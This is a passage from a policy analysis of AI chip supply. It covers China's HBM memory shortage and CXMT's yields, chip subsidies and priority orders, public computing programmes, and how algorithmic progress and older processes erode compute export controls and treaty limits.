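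The stockpile may have hidden the effect of the HBM controls for almost two years. At 805,000 accelerators a year, Huawei alone would use 11.4 million stacks in about 21 months, so if it began at the start of 2025, the stock would run out around the end of September 2026. This estimate is rough, because other Chinese designers needed memory too and Huawei may have built fewer accelerators. But it fits Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), which described an intense shortage in October. Chinese chipmakers were buying HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price, and Huawei, Cambricon and two others had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%.

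Reuters reported that CXMT's HBM3E had a yield of only 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, and one source said it performed more like the previous generation. CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of December. In August, Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips* had relayed a report that CXMT was producing small quantities, perhaps the samples it sent to customers, and planned an expansion for 2027. A year earlier, Chen's *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* had reported a forecast of mass production in 2026, which now looks about a year too early. The forecast of 2 million stacks also looks high, unless most of them were older types of HBM.

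CXMT can increase its output a good deal by raising its yield, without buying another machine. If it builds 8 million stacks, a 25% yield gives 2 million good ones, and a 70% yield would give 5.6 million. Tool controls can slow that improvement, but they can't prevent engineers from learning how to raise yields.

Demand in China remains well above supply. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026) relayed a report that Huawei was limiting foreign deliveries because it couldn't supply its domestic customers. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes Cambricon needs SMIC's wafers and scarce HBM to meet its target. Even at four stacks per chip, those 500,000 chips would use all 2 million HBM stacks forecast for CXMT. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of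 the country's domestic market* expect local chips to take nearly the whole market, but that can happen simply because imports have stopped.

So far, the HBM controls seem to have restricted China's output more than the tool controls have. They have also created customers for CXMT memory that would be hard to sell in an open market. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that cutting off China's chip supply would encourage it to build a supply chain without American involvement.

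### Subsidies, priority orders and public computing

Governments have also tried to secure more of the supply for themselves. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support chip factories, and TSMC's Arizona site was awarded $6.6 billion of that. Akimitsu argues that industrial policy can make the supply chain less concentrated because the concentration results from where companies built their plants, not from geology. He finds the same pattern in minerals. China produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, though the ore that contains it is common.

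A factory that opens in 2028 or 2029 will supply chips in the years for which today's orders are the least reliable guide to demand. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, recalls the American telecoms boom, when listed companies' capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000 and then fell to $49 billion in 2002. Much of the fibre stayed useful for years, but accelerators lose their value far sooner, so subsidising a stock of them is riskier for a government than subsidising a factory that can also make phone chips. Marciniak recommends building in stages and making the companies that create a risk pay their share of it. A government could, for example, pay for the building first and release the money for tools only when customers sign binding contracts.

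Dependence on Taiwan can justify a factory even if demand proves inflated. Suppose a spare fab costs a government $1 billion a year to keep ready, and its output would be worth $50 billion in a year when Taiwan couldn't ship chips. The fab is worth the money if the chance of such a year is above 2%. But it provides little insurance if its dies still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, so subsidies need to cover every input whose loss would stop production. Spreading advanced fabs across six countries would make the supply less vulnerable to a blockade than relying on Taiwan, but monitoring them would be harder because six governments would have to admit inspectors.

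A government can get chips sooner by issuing priority orders than by building factories. Under the Defense Production Act, the American government can require companies to fill orders for national defence before others. The European Union's Chips Act allows similar orders in a declared crisis, for certain plants with official status under the act. Such orders change who gets the chips but don't increase supply, and an American order has little direct power over a fab in Taiwan. Even if a government's logic dies are made first, it may still have to wait for memory.

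Limited chip production also constrains public computing programmes. The EU has planned AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five of them would need 500,000 accelerators, about as many as Amazon expects to receive from Nvidia in six months. Universities and start-ups could gain a lot from access to them, but while production is limited, every accelerator in a public data centre is one that another buyer doesn't get. Governments that announce these programmes before they have buildings and power also add early orders to the queue.

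Alliances are necessary because no country controls the whole chain. American controls on tools depend on the Netherlands and Japan, and the controls on HBM depend on South Korea. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that shared export controls are hard to protect against a member that later breaks the agreement. Shortages also give companies a reason to seek suppliers outside the alliance. An article on the website of the Office of Senator Banks (2026) reported that Apple had negotiated with two Chinese memory makers during the shortage. One expert quoted in the article expected most global firms to use the Chinese memory maker CXMT only as a secondary source, but even those orders would help pay for its expansion.

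### How control weakens

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount falls to a third every year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would then take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. Their draft treaty leaves up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Training the model on that many chips would take two years today, but nine days in four years, so the draft also bans some AI research. They say they are "not excited" about the ban, but they fear that ordinary consumer computers would otherwise become dangerous.

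Older manufacturing processes can also be good enough. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei was using large clusters and its own memory to make up for weaker chips, with the Ascend 960 due in 2027. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether SMIC could double its wafer production while Huawei used advanced packaging to combine smaller dies. This approach needs more silicon and electricity for the same work, but a government that values independence may accept that.

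A small share of the world's computing can still be a large amount. Suppose China makes only 250,000 910Cs in a year, each capable of 800 trillion operations a second, and a developer runs them all at 40% of that speed for 90 days. They would complete about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, 600 times the limit in the draft treaty. Controls that leave China with a few per cent of Nvidia's output may therefore keep its developers behind American ones without keeping them below a fixed limit.

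In defence of controls, Sastry and colleagues accept that each level of ability gets cheaper to reach, but they expect the most capable systems to need more and more computing, so only a few developers will be able to build them. This is a good argument for a government that wants to watch the leading developers or stay ahead of a rival, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, the argument is weak, because more people can reach that level every year. They also concede that some specialised models already fall outside this kind of control. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took about a hundredth of the computing that GPT-4 did.

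Defenders can also argue that a delay is useful even if it is temporary. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* notes that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, and Epoch AI expects China's memory gap to narrow as its HBM output grows through 2030. A few years could still be enough to negotiate an agreement or develop better safeguards, but only if governments use the time to do so. Production controls would be easiest to set up now, while few companies make the essential parts and tools.
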